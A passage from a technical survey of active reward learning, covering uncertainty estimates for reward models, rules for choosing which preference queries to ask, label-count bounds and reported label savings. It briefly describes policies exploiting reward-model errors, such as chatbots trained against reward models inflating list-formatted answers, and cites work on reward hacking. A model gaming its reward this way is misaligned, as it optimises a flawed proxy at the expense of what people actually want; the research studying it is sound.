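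Epistemic neural networks reduce the computation an ensemble needs by sharing most of the model among its members. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built on a language model with nine billion parameters. The language model turns a prompt and a response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents them. A small network on top, called the main head, turns the embedding into the ordinary reward prediction. Another 100 heads each add the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels.

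The fixed networks keep the heads different. On labelled data, each trainable network learns to compensate for its fixed partner, so the sum of their outputs is similar across heads. Away from the labelled data, the trainable networks have not learned to compensate, so the random fixed networks make the heads disagree. Training the 100 heads does not update the language model, but training the main head does. The added networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

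Because the heads share an embedding, their disagreement does not measure uncertainty in the embedding itself. If two responses had the same embedding, each head would score them equally and predict a preference of 50%. The pair would then look like the familiar pair of grasps, whose labels are pure noise and not worth a query, even if people strongly preferred one response. As future work, Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network. They judge their system by the labels it saves and report no test of whether the heads disagree where the reward is wrong.

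#### A distribution over the last layer

Last-layer Bayesian methods replace the many heads with a probability distribution over one. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and the method starts from a normal distribution over the weights. After training, it approximates the updated distribution by another normal distribution, centred on the best weights and matched to how sharply the fit worsens around them. This is the Laplace approximation. The uncertainty of a response is then

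u(z) = √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = cI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

Here c sets how narrow the starting distribution is, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over all labelled comparisons. For each comparison, d is the difference between the two responses' embeddings and p is the predicted preference. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty along its d. If one direction in the embedding represented length and the compared responses never differed along it, the uncertainty about how length affects the reward would not change.

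The method needs one model and one matrix, whose size depends on the embedding and not on the number of labels. When the weights change, every p changes and the whole sum has to be recomputed. Some implementations, including the one in *RewardUQ*, leave out the factor p(1 − p) so that each new label only adds a term. Like the small heads, the method can't represent uncertainty about a difference that the embedding leaves out.

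#### A Kalman filter in a subspace

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) models uncertainty across the whole network but restricts the directions in which the weights can vary. The main experiments use a surrogate with two hidden layers of 64 units, which has about 5,000 weights. A full covariance matrix, which records how the uncertainties of these weights are related, would have about 25 million entries.

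To find a smaller space, they train the network on eight labelled queries, saving 200 snapshots of its weights. A singular value decomposition then extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. From then on, 200 coordinates describe every network the method uses, so the covariance matrix has 40,000 entries.

An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm from navigation and signal processing, updates a normal distribution over these coordinates after each answer. Let μ be its mean, Σ its covariance, ŷ the predicted preference and y the answer. H is the slope of the prediction with respect to the coordinates, and v is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. For a single predicted probability, the update is

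K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + v)

μ_new = μ + K(y − ŷ)

Σ_new = Σ − KHΣ.

The mean moves in proportion to the prediction error, y − ŷ. The gain K sets the size and direction of the move, and is larger where the filter's estimate is less certain. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the method never has to retrain on old ones.

The filter is weakest when the surrogate is confident and wrong. The slope H contains the factor ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is 0.25 at a prediction of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%. The gain approaches zero as the slope does, so an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction may hardly change the weights. The covariance, like the σ of a Gaussian process, also never grows in response to a surprising answer.

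Zhou and Bıyık tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each. A program answered the queries, making mistakes roughly 5 to 15% of the time. The filter predicted held-out answers significantly better than an ensemble of five networks, dropout and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. It did about as well as a method that draws many samples of the last layer's weights, but took 12 minutes instead of 780. The ensemble took about five times as long as the filter. The speed comparison favours the filter because the other methods retrained on all previous answers, but when Zhou and Bıyık cut that retraining to match the filter's computation, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation no longer learned the preferences.

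Choosing queries by information gain clearly helped the ensemble but did not significantly improve the filter over random queries, so the filter's advantage did not come from better queries. Policies trained on the different surrogates performed about equally well. When crowd workers answered the queries, no method predicted preferences well or benefited from choosing its queries. Zhou and Bıyık think this is because the workers had different preferences, which a single normal distribution cannot represent. They leave open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

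### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Gleave and Irving (2022) found early on, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, that ensembles were harder to use well with language models. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuned every copy on people's comparisons of summaries. For each copy, each comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all.

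In the first experiment, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and chose one to learn from, up to 4,096 in all. Choosing the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Nor was choosing the one whose prediction was nearest to 50%, or following the preferences of one randomly picked ensemble member.

This failure could have come from the uncertainty estimates or from the way the algorithm used them. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and used it to generate new labels. This gave them the exact probability of every answer, so they could separate the ensemble's error from the noise in the labels. They measured the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25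 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would have a correlation below 1, because it predicts the typical size of an error and some errors are small by luck. But with a correlation this low, the ensemble must often have been confident about wrong predictions.

Yet the average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when the ensemble gave a preference a 70% chance, it was right about 70% of the time. Such calibration is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. A model that gave every prediction 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show where more labels would help.

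Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, which also leaves the members little room to differ. The study covered only summarisation, and this explanation was a conjecture.

Eisenstein and colleagues later tested it directly. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and scored its choice with the others. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the first scored the choice higher than the rest did. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained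 model would therefore understate how uncertain the choice was.

Pretraining each member separately makes an ensemble more varied, but it requires several complete pretraining runs and doesn't remove errors that all the members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots against their reward models, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with three of the five members and with the full ensemble. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so there was no obvious reason in the labels to favour them.

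Members of an ensemble can agree far from the data and still be wrong. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries within the range they have seen, and three models learn to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points of reward for each extra unit of length. When one summary is one unit longer than another, the models predict that people will prefer the longer one with probabilities of 71%, 73% and 75%. When it is ten units longer, all three probabilities are above 99.9%. If people in fact dislike summaries that long, all three models are wrong. The spread of their scores has grown tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, but their predicted preferences are nearly identical, so a method that chose queries by disagreement in predicted preferences would pass over this pair.

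Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that estimators which ignore distance from the training data, including dropout and epistemic neural networks, may fail in the same way. Fixed random networks should help, but only if the differences between them are large compared with the trend all the heads have learned.

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models have no shared bias, the true reward of a policy trained on the average of n models approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the shortfall. If every model overvalues lists, the average also overvalues them, however large n is.

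### Tests on unfamiliar behaviour

*RewardUQ* compared four estimators on language reward models: an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights spread through the model), dropout and the last-layer method. The models learned from one set of comparisons and were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark whose comparisons come from other sources. The average error in their predicted probabilities was typically less than 10 percentage points, and no estimator was consistently best. Starting from a model already trained to predict rewards mattered more than the choice of estimator.

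*RewardUQ* also tested the estimators' upper and lower bounds on each preference. The bounds scored well, but the measure penalises only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so bounds of 0 and 100% would score perfectly yet be useless for choosing questions. A separate score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones. On this score, the gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

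Results from the distance-based estimator of Xu and colleagues give the premise its best support. They trained it on one dataset of human preferences and tested it on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. On both, accuracy fell as the estimated uncertainty rose, and the uncertainty was higher than on data from the training source. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model for judgement improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs.

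*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compared uncertainty estimates on ordinary chat and on five specialised datasets unlike the training data. Two existing methods, BTE and BRME, failed to distinguish the unfamiliar data, giving nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. The paper's own method did better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested dropout, ensembles and conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out examples. Predictions with low uncertainty were generally more accurate than randomly selected ones, but the benefit varied between three datasets. Standard conformal intervals carry a guarantee only for new data that resemble the held-out examples, and a policy's outputs move away from those examples during training.

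Benchmarks contain fixed responses, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever the surrogate overrates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to training conditions. It trained two reward models on labels from a known "gold" reward and measured how their disagreement on each response correlated with its gold score. For ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. For responses generated adversarially to make the models disagree, it was −0.70, so greater disagreement went with worse responses. But because the search targeted disagreement, it could not find responses that both models overrated by the same amount.

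*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states the fourth premise as an assumption that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. This strong form fails for ensembles, since the long summaries and the lists show that the error can be large while the members agree. There is reasonable support for a weaker form, that predictions with high uncertainty are wrong more often than those with low uncertainty. Even this depends on the estimator and the data, and the best evidence for it comes from fixed benchmarks rather than from policies in training.

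Active learning can therefore reasonably use high uncertainty to choose questions, but low uncertainty is a poor reason to skip one. New labels will correct the errors that all members share only if another method, such as random querying, shows a person the behaviour.

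## Which question to ask next

Acquisition functions are formulas that score candidate queries. Some give higher scores to queries that make the surrogate more accurate overall, while others give higher scores to queries that lead to a better policy. Improving the policy may require the surrogate to be accurate in only a few places.

### Scores for learning the reward

Suppose several reward models are all plausible given the answers so far, and each assigns a probability p to the person preferring A to B. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities, and let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the entropy, in bits, of an answer with probability p. Four possible scores for the comparison are:

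- predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- volume removal: 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²
- variance of the predicted choice: Var(p)
- information gain: H(p̄) − E[H(p)]

Predictive entropy and volume removal depend only on the average prediction. Both are highest when that average is 50% and fall as it moves toward 0% or 100%, so they rank comparisons in the same order. The variance and the information gain also depend on how much the models disagree.

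The ten models' predictions average 50% for each of the two pairs of grasps from the previous section, but they differ from one another only for the unfamiliar pair.

| Score | Familiar pair (all 50%) | Unfamiliar pair (half 90%, half 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the predicted choice | 0 | 0.16 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

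An algorithm that used either of the top two scores would be indifferent between a worthless question and a useful one.

The variance is the simplest score that avoids this, and Christiano and colleagues used a rule of this kind when they chose clips by ensemble disagreement. Variance can still rank queries differently from information gain. When the models disagree only slightly, the information gain is close to Var(p) / (2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)), so the same variance gives a larger gain when the average prediction is near 0 or 1. Suppose half the models predict a 35% chance that the person prefers A, and half predict 65%. The variance is 0.0225 and the gain is 0.07 bits. If half predict 1% and half 21%, the variance is only 0.01, but the gain is 0.09 bits. In this second case the person will probably prefer B, which would provide little information, but a preference for A would almost rule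 out the models that predicted 1%.

The algorithm estimates the information gain by sampling reward functions from its current probability distribution over them, calculating p for each, and taking the averages. Zhou and Bıyık apply the same formula to neural networks by sampling the network's weights.

### Why volume removal can favour identical options

The name "volume removal" comes from picturing learning as cutting away wrong hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a reward function, weighted by its current probability. When the person answers, the algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that reward function. The volume removed is the total weight lost.

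If A and B are the same behaviour, every reward function gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half the volume, the most that a question with two answers can remove on average. But the weights keep the same proportions, so rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as before the question.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query offering the same trajectory K times always reaches the maximum volume removal, 1 − 1/K. Volume removal still worked well in earlier studies, they argue, because the search for the best query usually stops at a local maximum, and such queries can be more informative than the global one.

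Even when the two options differ, they may be too similar for a person to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for plates. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal would divide the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would rule out half the possibilities if the person were a perfect judge, but a real person could not see the difference between those speeds.

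Information gain avoids such questions without an extra term for how easy they are to answer. H(p̄) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and E[H(p)] is the uncertainty that would remain even with the person's reward function known, which is the person's own indecision. The best queries have answers that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. A query with identical options has a gain of zero, the lowest possible. Computing information gain takes about as long as computing volume removal.

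An "About Equal" button also helps. In Bıyık and colleagues' model of the person, a parameter δ sets the smallest difference in reward that the person notices. With δ = 1, the model predicts that someone who sees two identical trajectories will press the button 46% of the time and choose each trajectory 27% of the time. Identical options then no longer maximise volume removal, because the three answers are not equally likely. In simulations with 100 artificial users, the button sped up learning under both rules, but learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, whether or not the button was available. The "About Equal" answers themselves provided part of the benefit, since the algorithm learned more slowly in three of the four environments when it discarded them.

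#### The user study

Bıyık and colleagues then tested the two rules on people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed an object towards baskets, and twelve judged a real single-armed Fetch robot as it reached past obstacles. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question. After each answer, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice had been and said whether they could tell the options apart.

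Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did for the car and the tossing robot. In those two settings, participants also watched the behaviour that each learned reward produced and significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

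The study compared information gain with a rule that has a known defect, and it included no random questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. The participants also first ranked the features in plain language to make their preferences more consistent, which brought their answers closer to fitting a linear reward, the form used for the surrogate.

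#### When to stop

Answering a question also takes someone's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty c from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is 0.05 bits for every question and the best remaining one would gain 0.03, the robot stops. The penalty can also vary between questions. In one experiment, they lowered it when the two trajectories differed mainly in a single feature, since such questions should be easier to interpret.

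They describe this stopping rule as optimal because answers overlap in what they reveal, so the total gain from a list of questions can never exceed the sum of their separate gains. The proof covers only lists fixed in advance. An algorithm that chooses its second question after receiving the first answer can sometimes do better, because a first answer that isn't worth asking for on its own may still show which second question would be decisive.

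Bıyık and colleagues show that a greedy method, which chooses one question at a time, collects at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best fixed sequence when given ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95% of that information takes about three times as many questions. The result assumes a finite set of candidate queries and no sampling error.

#### Where information gain falls short

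Information gain can identify easy questions only if the model of how the person answers is accurate. The standard model assumes that people weigh every feature of both trajectories. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives each feature a coefficient in each query that sets how strongly the feature affects the answer. The robot can then direct a person's attention to the features whose importance is still unclear, and use information gain to select trajectories that differ in those features.

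Choosing questions by information gain can also stop helping when the reward has many dimensions. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, random questions needed 958 answers to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Information gain needed 563, and a rule called Boundary Lookahead needed 413. As the number of dimensions grew, information gain lost its advantage, and at the highest number tested it needed more answers than random choice. Errors in the answers raised all the counts but increased the relative benefit of choosing questions actively. The counts also depend heavily on which pairs are in the test. When the test left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 answers.

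### What an answer is worth to the policy

A more accurate surrogate does not always change what the robot does. Suppose the robot must choose one of three grasps. The first has a known reward of 10. The surrogate predicts a reward of 9 for the second, with a standard deviation of 2, and a reward of 2 for the third, with a standard deviation of 4. Without further information, the robot uses the first grasp.

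If the robot learned the rival's exact reward, it would switch only if that reward was above 10. A rival worth 12 would bring a gain of 2, and one worth 7 would bring nothing. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average gain is

(μ − 10) Φ(m) + σ φ(m), with m = (μ − 10)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below m. For the rival, m is −0.5 and the gain is −1 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.352 = 0.40. For the poor grasp, m is −2 and the gain is −8 × 0.0228 + 4 × 0.0540 = 0.03. Perfect knowledge of the rival is worth about twelve times as much, although the robot is twice as uncertain about the poor grasp.

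| Score | Rival (9 ± 2) | Poor grasp (2 ± 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward | 4 | 16 |
| Information gain from a rating with noise variance 1 | 1.16 bits | 2.04 bits |
| Probability of improvement | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Expected improvement | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Rules that aim to learn the reward would therefore ask about the poor grasp. That is reasonable if someone wants to know the reward for its own sake, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the study of animal behaviour as an example. The paper proposes a different rule for training an apprentice policy from demonstrations, because seeking information about the reward may mean precisely measuring states that the apprentice already avoids.

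#### Improvement and optimism

Probability of improvement and expected improvement come from Bayesian optimisation. In the form that Daniel and colleagues used for robot ratings, they are

PI(o) = Φ(m) and EI(o) = (μ(o) − r* − ξ) Φ(m) + σ(o) φ(m), with m = (μ(o) − r* − ξ)/σ(o).

μ(o) and σ(o) are the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty for outcome o, r* is the reward of the best outcome rated so far, and ξ is a small margin that increases exploration. With r* = 10 and ξ = 0, expected improvement equals the gain calculated for the grasps.

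Probability of improvement ignores the size of the improvement. A grasp with an expected worth of 10.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an 84% chance of being worth more than 10, so this rule would rank it above the rival. Its expected improvement is only 0.11. That figure overstates the value of asking, because the robot could gain 0.10 by switching to the grasp without a question, and the answer would add less than 0.01.

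An upper confidence bound scores each outcome optimistically, as μ(o) + kσ(o). With k = 2, the rival scores 13 and the poor grasp 10, but the poor grasp scores higher once k exceeds 3.5. The recommended k grows with the number of ratings and features. For ten ratings, five features and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the formula that Daniel and colleagues quote gives a k of about 5.3, so the robot would ask about the poor grasp.

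Daniel and colleagues compared these rules, and a portfolio method that switches between them, on a simulated five-jointed arm. The final rewards differed little, but the number of ratings required varied considerably. The upper confidence bound required many. Probability of improvement required the fewest and ended with a slightly lower reward than the others, and Daniel and colleagues chose it for the grasping trials.

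#### Expected value of information

The expected value of information measures directly how much an answer should improve the robot's choice. Let Q(a) be the total future reward after action a, and let y run over the possible answers to a question q. Then

EVOI(q) = Σ P(y) · max E[Q(a) | y] − max E[Q(a)],

where both maxima are over the robot's actions. The value is zero if the robot would choose the same action after every answer. Errors in the answers reduce it. In the example, a rating of the rival with a standard error of 2 is worth 0.20, half as much as perfect knowledge.

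*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses this quantity in a method for robots that are already at work. The robot first trains on many tasks with different reward functions. At work, it asks a person to choose between two actions whenever the value of the best available question exceeds a threshold. In one example, a simulated car stuck behind a slower one asks whether to overtake on the right, as a bold driver would, or slow down, as a cautious driver would. The version of the quantity given above follows the paper's description in words. The printed formula puts the maximum inside the average over reward functions, which would make the value zero for every question, because beliefs averaged over the possible answers equal the current beliefs.

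A study with 22 people compared the value-of-information rule with random questions and with a rule that asked whenever the value of the best action was uncertain. The three methods asked an average of 8.2, 8.8 and 10.3 questions, respectively. For participants who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their preference by 8% with the value-of-information rule, 11% with random questions and 15% with the uncertainty rule. On average, the uncertainty rule repeated its previous question more than eight times, while the value-of-information rule never did. Participants rated the value-of-information rule significantly above random questions on all five survey statements, but above the uncertainty rule on only one, that the car asked at the important decision points.

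The calculation assumes that the robot will ask no more questions during the run after this one, which can make the current question look more useful than it is. It also averages the values of policies that are each given their task. This assumes that the robot will later act as though its uncertainty were gone, which makes asking look less urgent. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors partly cancel out, but they have no proof.

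### Expected policy divergence

The rules from Bayesian optimisation are designed to find the outcome with the highest reward, but a policy in training may no longer produce that outcome, or may already have settled. Daniel and colleagues therefore proposed expected policy divergence, which scores a question by how much the answer would change the next policy. For each outcome o that the person might rate, the algorithm does the following:

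1. It updates the policy with the current surrogate, which gives a baseline policy π̃.
2. It imagines a rating R for o, refits the surrogate with that rating, and updates the policy again, which gives π_R.
3. It measures the KL divergence between π_R and π̃.
4. It averages this divergence over the ratings that the surrogate considers plausible:

EPD(o) = E[KL(π_R ‖ π̃)].

The robot asks for a rating only if the highest score reaches a threshold κ. The score is zero if no plausible rating would affect the policy update, no matter how uncertain the surrogate is.

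The method takes a lot of computation because every imagined rating requires a new surrogate and a new policy update. To reduce this, Daniel and colleagues used only two imagined ratings per outcome, one standard deviation above the prediction and one below. A rating equal to the prediction would leave the expected rewards unchanged and so would not affect the policy.

Daniel and colleagues compared expected policy divergence with probability of improvement on the simulated arm, with thresholds set so that both reached similar rewards. Expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings, and its queries stopped when the policy converged, after about 400 attempts, whereas queries continued under probability of improvement. In that test, queries could cover only the robot's latest attempts, and each round of queries ended when the top-scoring outcome already had a rating. When they removed both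 restrictions, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many ratings as before, although it reached its best reward sooner. The number of ratings needed for expected policy divergence hardly changed.

On a simulated pendulum, expected policy divergence performed slightly better with fewer than half as many ratings. A program that made random errors answered the questions in these simulations. Daniel and colleagues did not compare it with another rule on the real pendulum, where the robot needed about eight human ratings.

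A rating can change the policy a lot without improving it. If two grasps are equally good, a rating that makes the robot switch from one to the other produces a high divergence but no gain in reward.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by comparing the rewards of whole policies. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot can take only four steps, and two routes could be best. Both pass a cherry and neither reaches a pear, but one collects an apple and the other collects corn. The robot therefore only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose a route, whereas a method that tries to learn every reward equally well asks about all four foods.

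This follows from the formula for a policy's total reward, G(π) = Σ f(s) r(s), where f(s) is how often policy π visits state s and r(s) is the reward there. When the robot subtracts one route's total from the other's, the cherry cancels and the pear never appears, which leaves the reward of the apple minus that of the corn.

The algorithm first needs a set of candidate policies that might be optimal. It draws reward functions at random from the surrogate's current distribution and trains a policy for each, a method known as Thompson sampling. It then selects the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question that should reveal most about that difference:

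π₁, π₂ = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′))

q* = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q).

With a Gaussian process surrogate and numerical ratings, the algorithm can compute both steps exactly by comparing variances. It also accepts comparisons and ratings of single states or longer clips, whereas many earlier rules worked with only one type of question.

Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to maximise information about which policy is optimal. They rejected this because the algorithm would have to track a probability for every possible policy, and because it would use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

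The rule relies on poor options being left out of the candidate set. In the example with three grasps, the poor one comes out best in only about 2% of the sampled reward functions, so it usually won't be a candidate. With ten samples, however, it would become one roughly one time in five. It would then be part of the most uncertain pair, and the robot would ask about it.

#### Results and costs

The clearest results come from two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of their movement. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's, so lower is better.

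| Rule, after 20 ratings | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidates trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

The new method first selected clips near the starting point for judgement, then clips further along the corridor as the policy learned to travel. It produced better policies, even though its surrogate was not necessarily more accurate overall. Neither information gain nor expected improvement was better than random choice on this task.

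On a simpler driving task, the new method had only a small advantage over information gain about the reward. On eight standard simulated robots, with a neural-network surrogate and 1,400 comparisons, it scored higher on average than random questions or information gain, but it did no better on a two-legged walker and did worse than random questions on a running robot called HalfCheetah. Part of the variation may come from the pool of possible questions, because the new method could also use clips from its candidate policies.

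Training those candidates is slow. In the corridor, a full run took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the simpler rules. Reusing the first set of candidates shortened a run to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but increased regret. The neural-network version took about four times as long as its competitors. Such a method makes sense when computing time is much easier to get than human answers.

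Lindner and colleagues also warn that a surrogate trained in this way may not transfer well to other environments, since the algorithm asks only about differences that matter for one task. In the food example, the robot would never learn the value of the pear, so it could not plan a route in a kitchen where pears were easy to reach. If people intend to reuse a surrogate, as Daniel and colleagues reused theirs for the pestle, it may help to ask questions that seem unnecessary for the first task.

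### Guarantees and their assumptions

Experiments compare rules for choosing questions on particular tasks, while a mathematical bound gives the number of labels that is enough for every problem that meets certain conditions. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves such a bound for an agent that learns in two phases. The agent first explores its environment without any reward. A person then labels selected actions as good or bad, and the agent uses these labels and its earlier experience to plan a policy.

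To choose the actions, the algorithm considers all models of the person that nearly agree on the actions it has already selected. It adds the action on which two of these models differ most. This calculation does not use the answers, so the person can label the whole batch at once. The number of labels is at most of the order of

H · dim² / Δ²,

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, and dim measures the complexity of the possible models of the person. It reflects how long a sequence of actions can be if the labels of the earlier ones never settle the next. For linear models with d features, dim is at most proportional to d.

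The margin Δ describes how reliable the person is. For every action, the probability that they answer "good" must differ from 50% by more than Δ. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would multiply the bound by nine.

The bound on the number of labels does not depend on the complexity of the environment or the required quality of the policy, because with binary rewards and a fixed margin, a limited number of labels is enough to determine the correct reward everywhere. After that, the policy can improve through more exploration without further labels. In a small simulation, active selection reached a policy within 0.02 of the optimum after about 70 labels, while passive learning needed about 200.

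The assumptions are strong. The person's answers must follow one of the models that the algorithm considers, and the environment must have either a finite number of states or a particular linear structure that lets exploration cover it. The margin rules out actions that people find ambiguous. Even when these assumptions hold, the bound describes only how the number of labels grows, not how many are needed. In the simulation, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum needed about 150 labels at a margin of 0.05, although 1/Δ² alone is 400 at that margin.

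#### Bounds that depend on the problem

A bound for the worst problem in a class gives little information about an easy one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) derives a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the comparisons. The setting is a fixed collection of language-model prompts, each with two responses, and the goal is to correctly predict which response people prefer in every pair.

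An estimate of the difference in reward between two responses can be very uncertain and still show which response people prefer. Suppose the difference very likely lies between 1 and 5. The range is wide, but the first response is clearly better. A range of −0.2 to 0.4 is much narrower, but it includes zero, so people could prefer either response. Standard methods of experimental design are based only on the width of the range, so they would choose the pair with the wide range.

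Zhao and Jun's practical rule instead chooses the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty, defined as half the width of the range minus the distance of its midpoint from zero. The wide range gives 2 − 3 = −1 and the narrow one gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the algorithm asks about the pair with the narrow range.

In one example, each of d pairs depends on its own parameter. The difference in reward is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small ε. A rule based on width spreads its questions evenly and needs about d/ε² labels. The new rule needs about d + 1/ε², because it concentrates on the last pair once the others are settled. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the new rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

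A second algorithm by Zhao and Jun has a guarantee for general linear rewards. The main term in its label bound is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of Var_λ(z) / (z · θ*)².

Here z is the feature difference between the two responses in a pair, θ* is the true reward weights, and λ is the share of questions about each pair. Var_λ(z) is the per-label variance of the estimated reward difference. The bound is large if some pair has nearly equal rewards and labels on the other pairs give little information about it.

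Zhao and Jun also prove that no reliable method can do much better on this term. Apart from constants and logarithms, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding lower limit if the reward differences never exceed 3, and at most about 19 times if they can reach 5.

However, the guarantee has further terms that can dominate. The algorithm begins with a warm-up whose length is set by a formula with large constants. For ten features, the warm-up requires more than a million labels. The practical rule has no warm-up, but Zhao and Jun's proof that it needs fewer labels covers only the example with separate parameters.

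Their target also leads to different questions from those in *Asking Easy Questions*. Information gain avoids near-ties because people answer them almost at random, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule selects them because the algorithm has to get every pair right and near-ties take the most labels. Yet a policy loses very little by choosing the worse of two almost equal responses. Zhao and Jun leave open how their measure of success relates to the performance of a language model trained on the learned reward. They also assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that no pair is exactly tied.

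*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives guarantees for the policy itself, with bounds on both the regret that builds up during training and the quality of the final policy. Its algorithm explores at random, collects pairs of trajectories in batches, and uses experimental design to choose which comparisons to ask for. Several people can answer a batch in parallel. The guarantees assume that a reinforcement learning algorithm can reliably find a good policy for any given reward.

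All these bounds assume that the answers follow the true reward apart from random error. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose an agent trains for K episodes and receives M labels in each, and let ω be the total amount by which the answers depart from the ideal preference model. Apart from logarithmic factors, any algorithm will on some problems have a regret of at least

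max(√(dHK/M), ω),

where d measures the size of the problem and H is again the number of steps in an episode. Four times as many labels per episode would halve the part of the bound that comes from random error, but would leave ω unchanged.

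## How many labels are saved

In experiments, the reported savings in labels range from a thousandfold to nothing. Much of this spread arises because active reward learning reduces the human's work in three separate ways, and a single figure often combines them:

- The surrogate scores behaviour that no human sees. The alternative is a person who judges everything.
- People label on-policy data, the behaviour of the policy as it now is. The alternative is to collect all the labels before training, on the behaviour of the starting policy.
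- An acquisition function chooses the queries. The alternative is to draw queries at random from the same behaviour.

Suppose a policy needs a million attempts, and a surrogate trained on 10,000 labels of early behaviour can score them all. The surrogate then reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 100. If on-policy labels reduce the 10,000 to 4,000, they save a further factor of 2.5, and if well-chosen queries reduce the 4,000 to 2,000, they save only a further factor of 2. The total saving is 500-fold. In the 2017 system, people reviewed about 0.1% of the behaviour, but little of that saving came from the choice of queries, since it made performance worse on some tasks.

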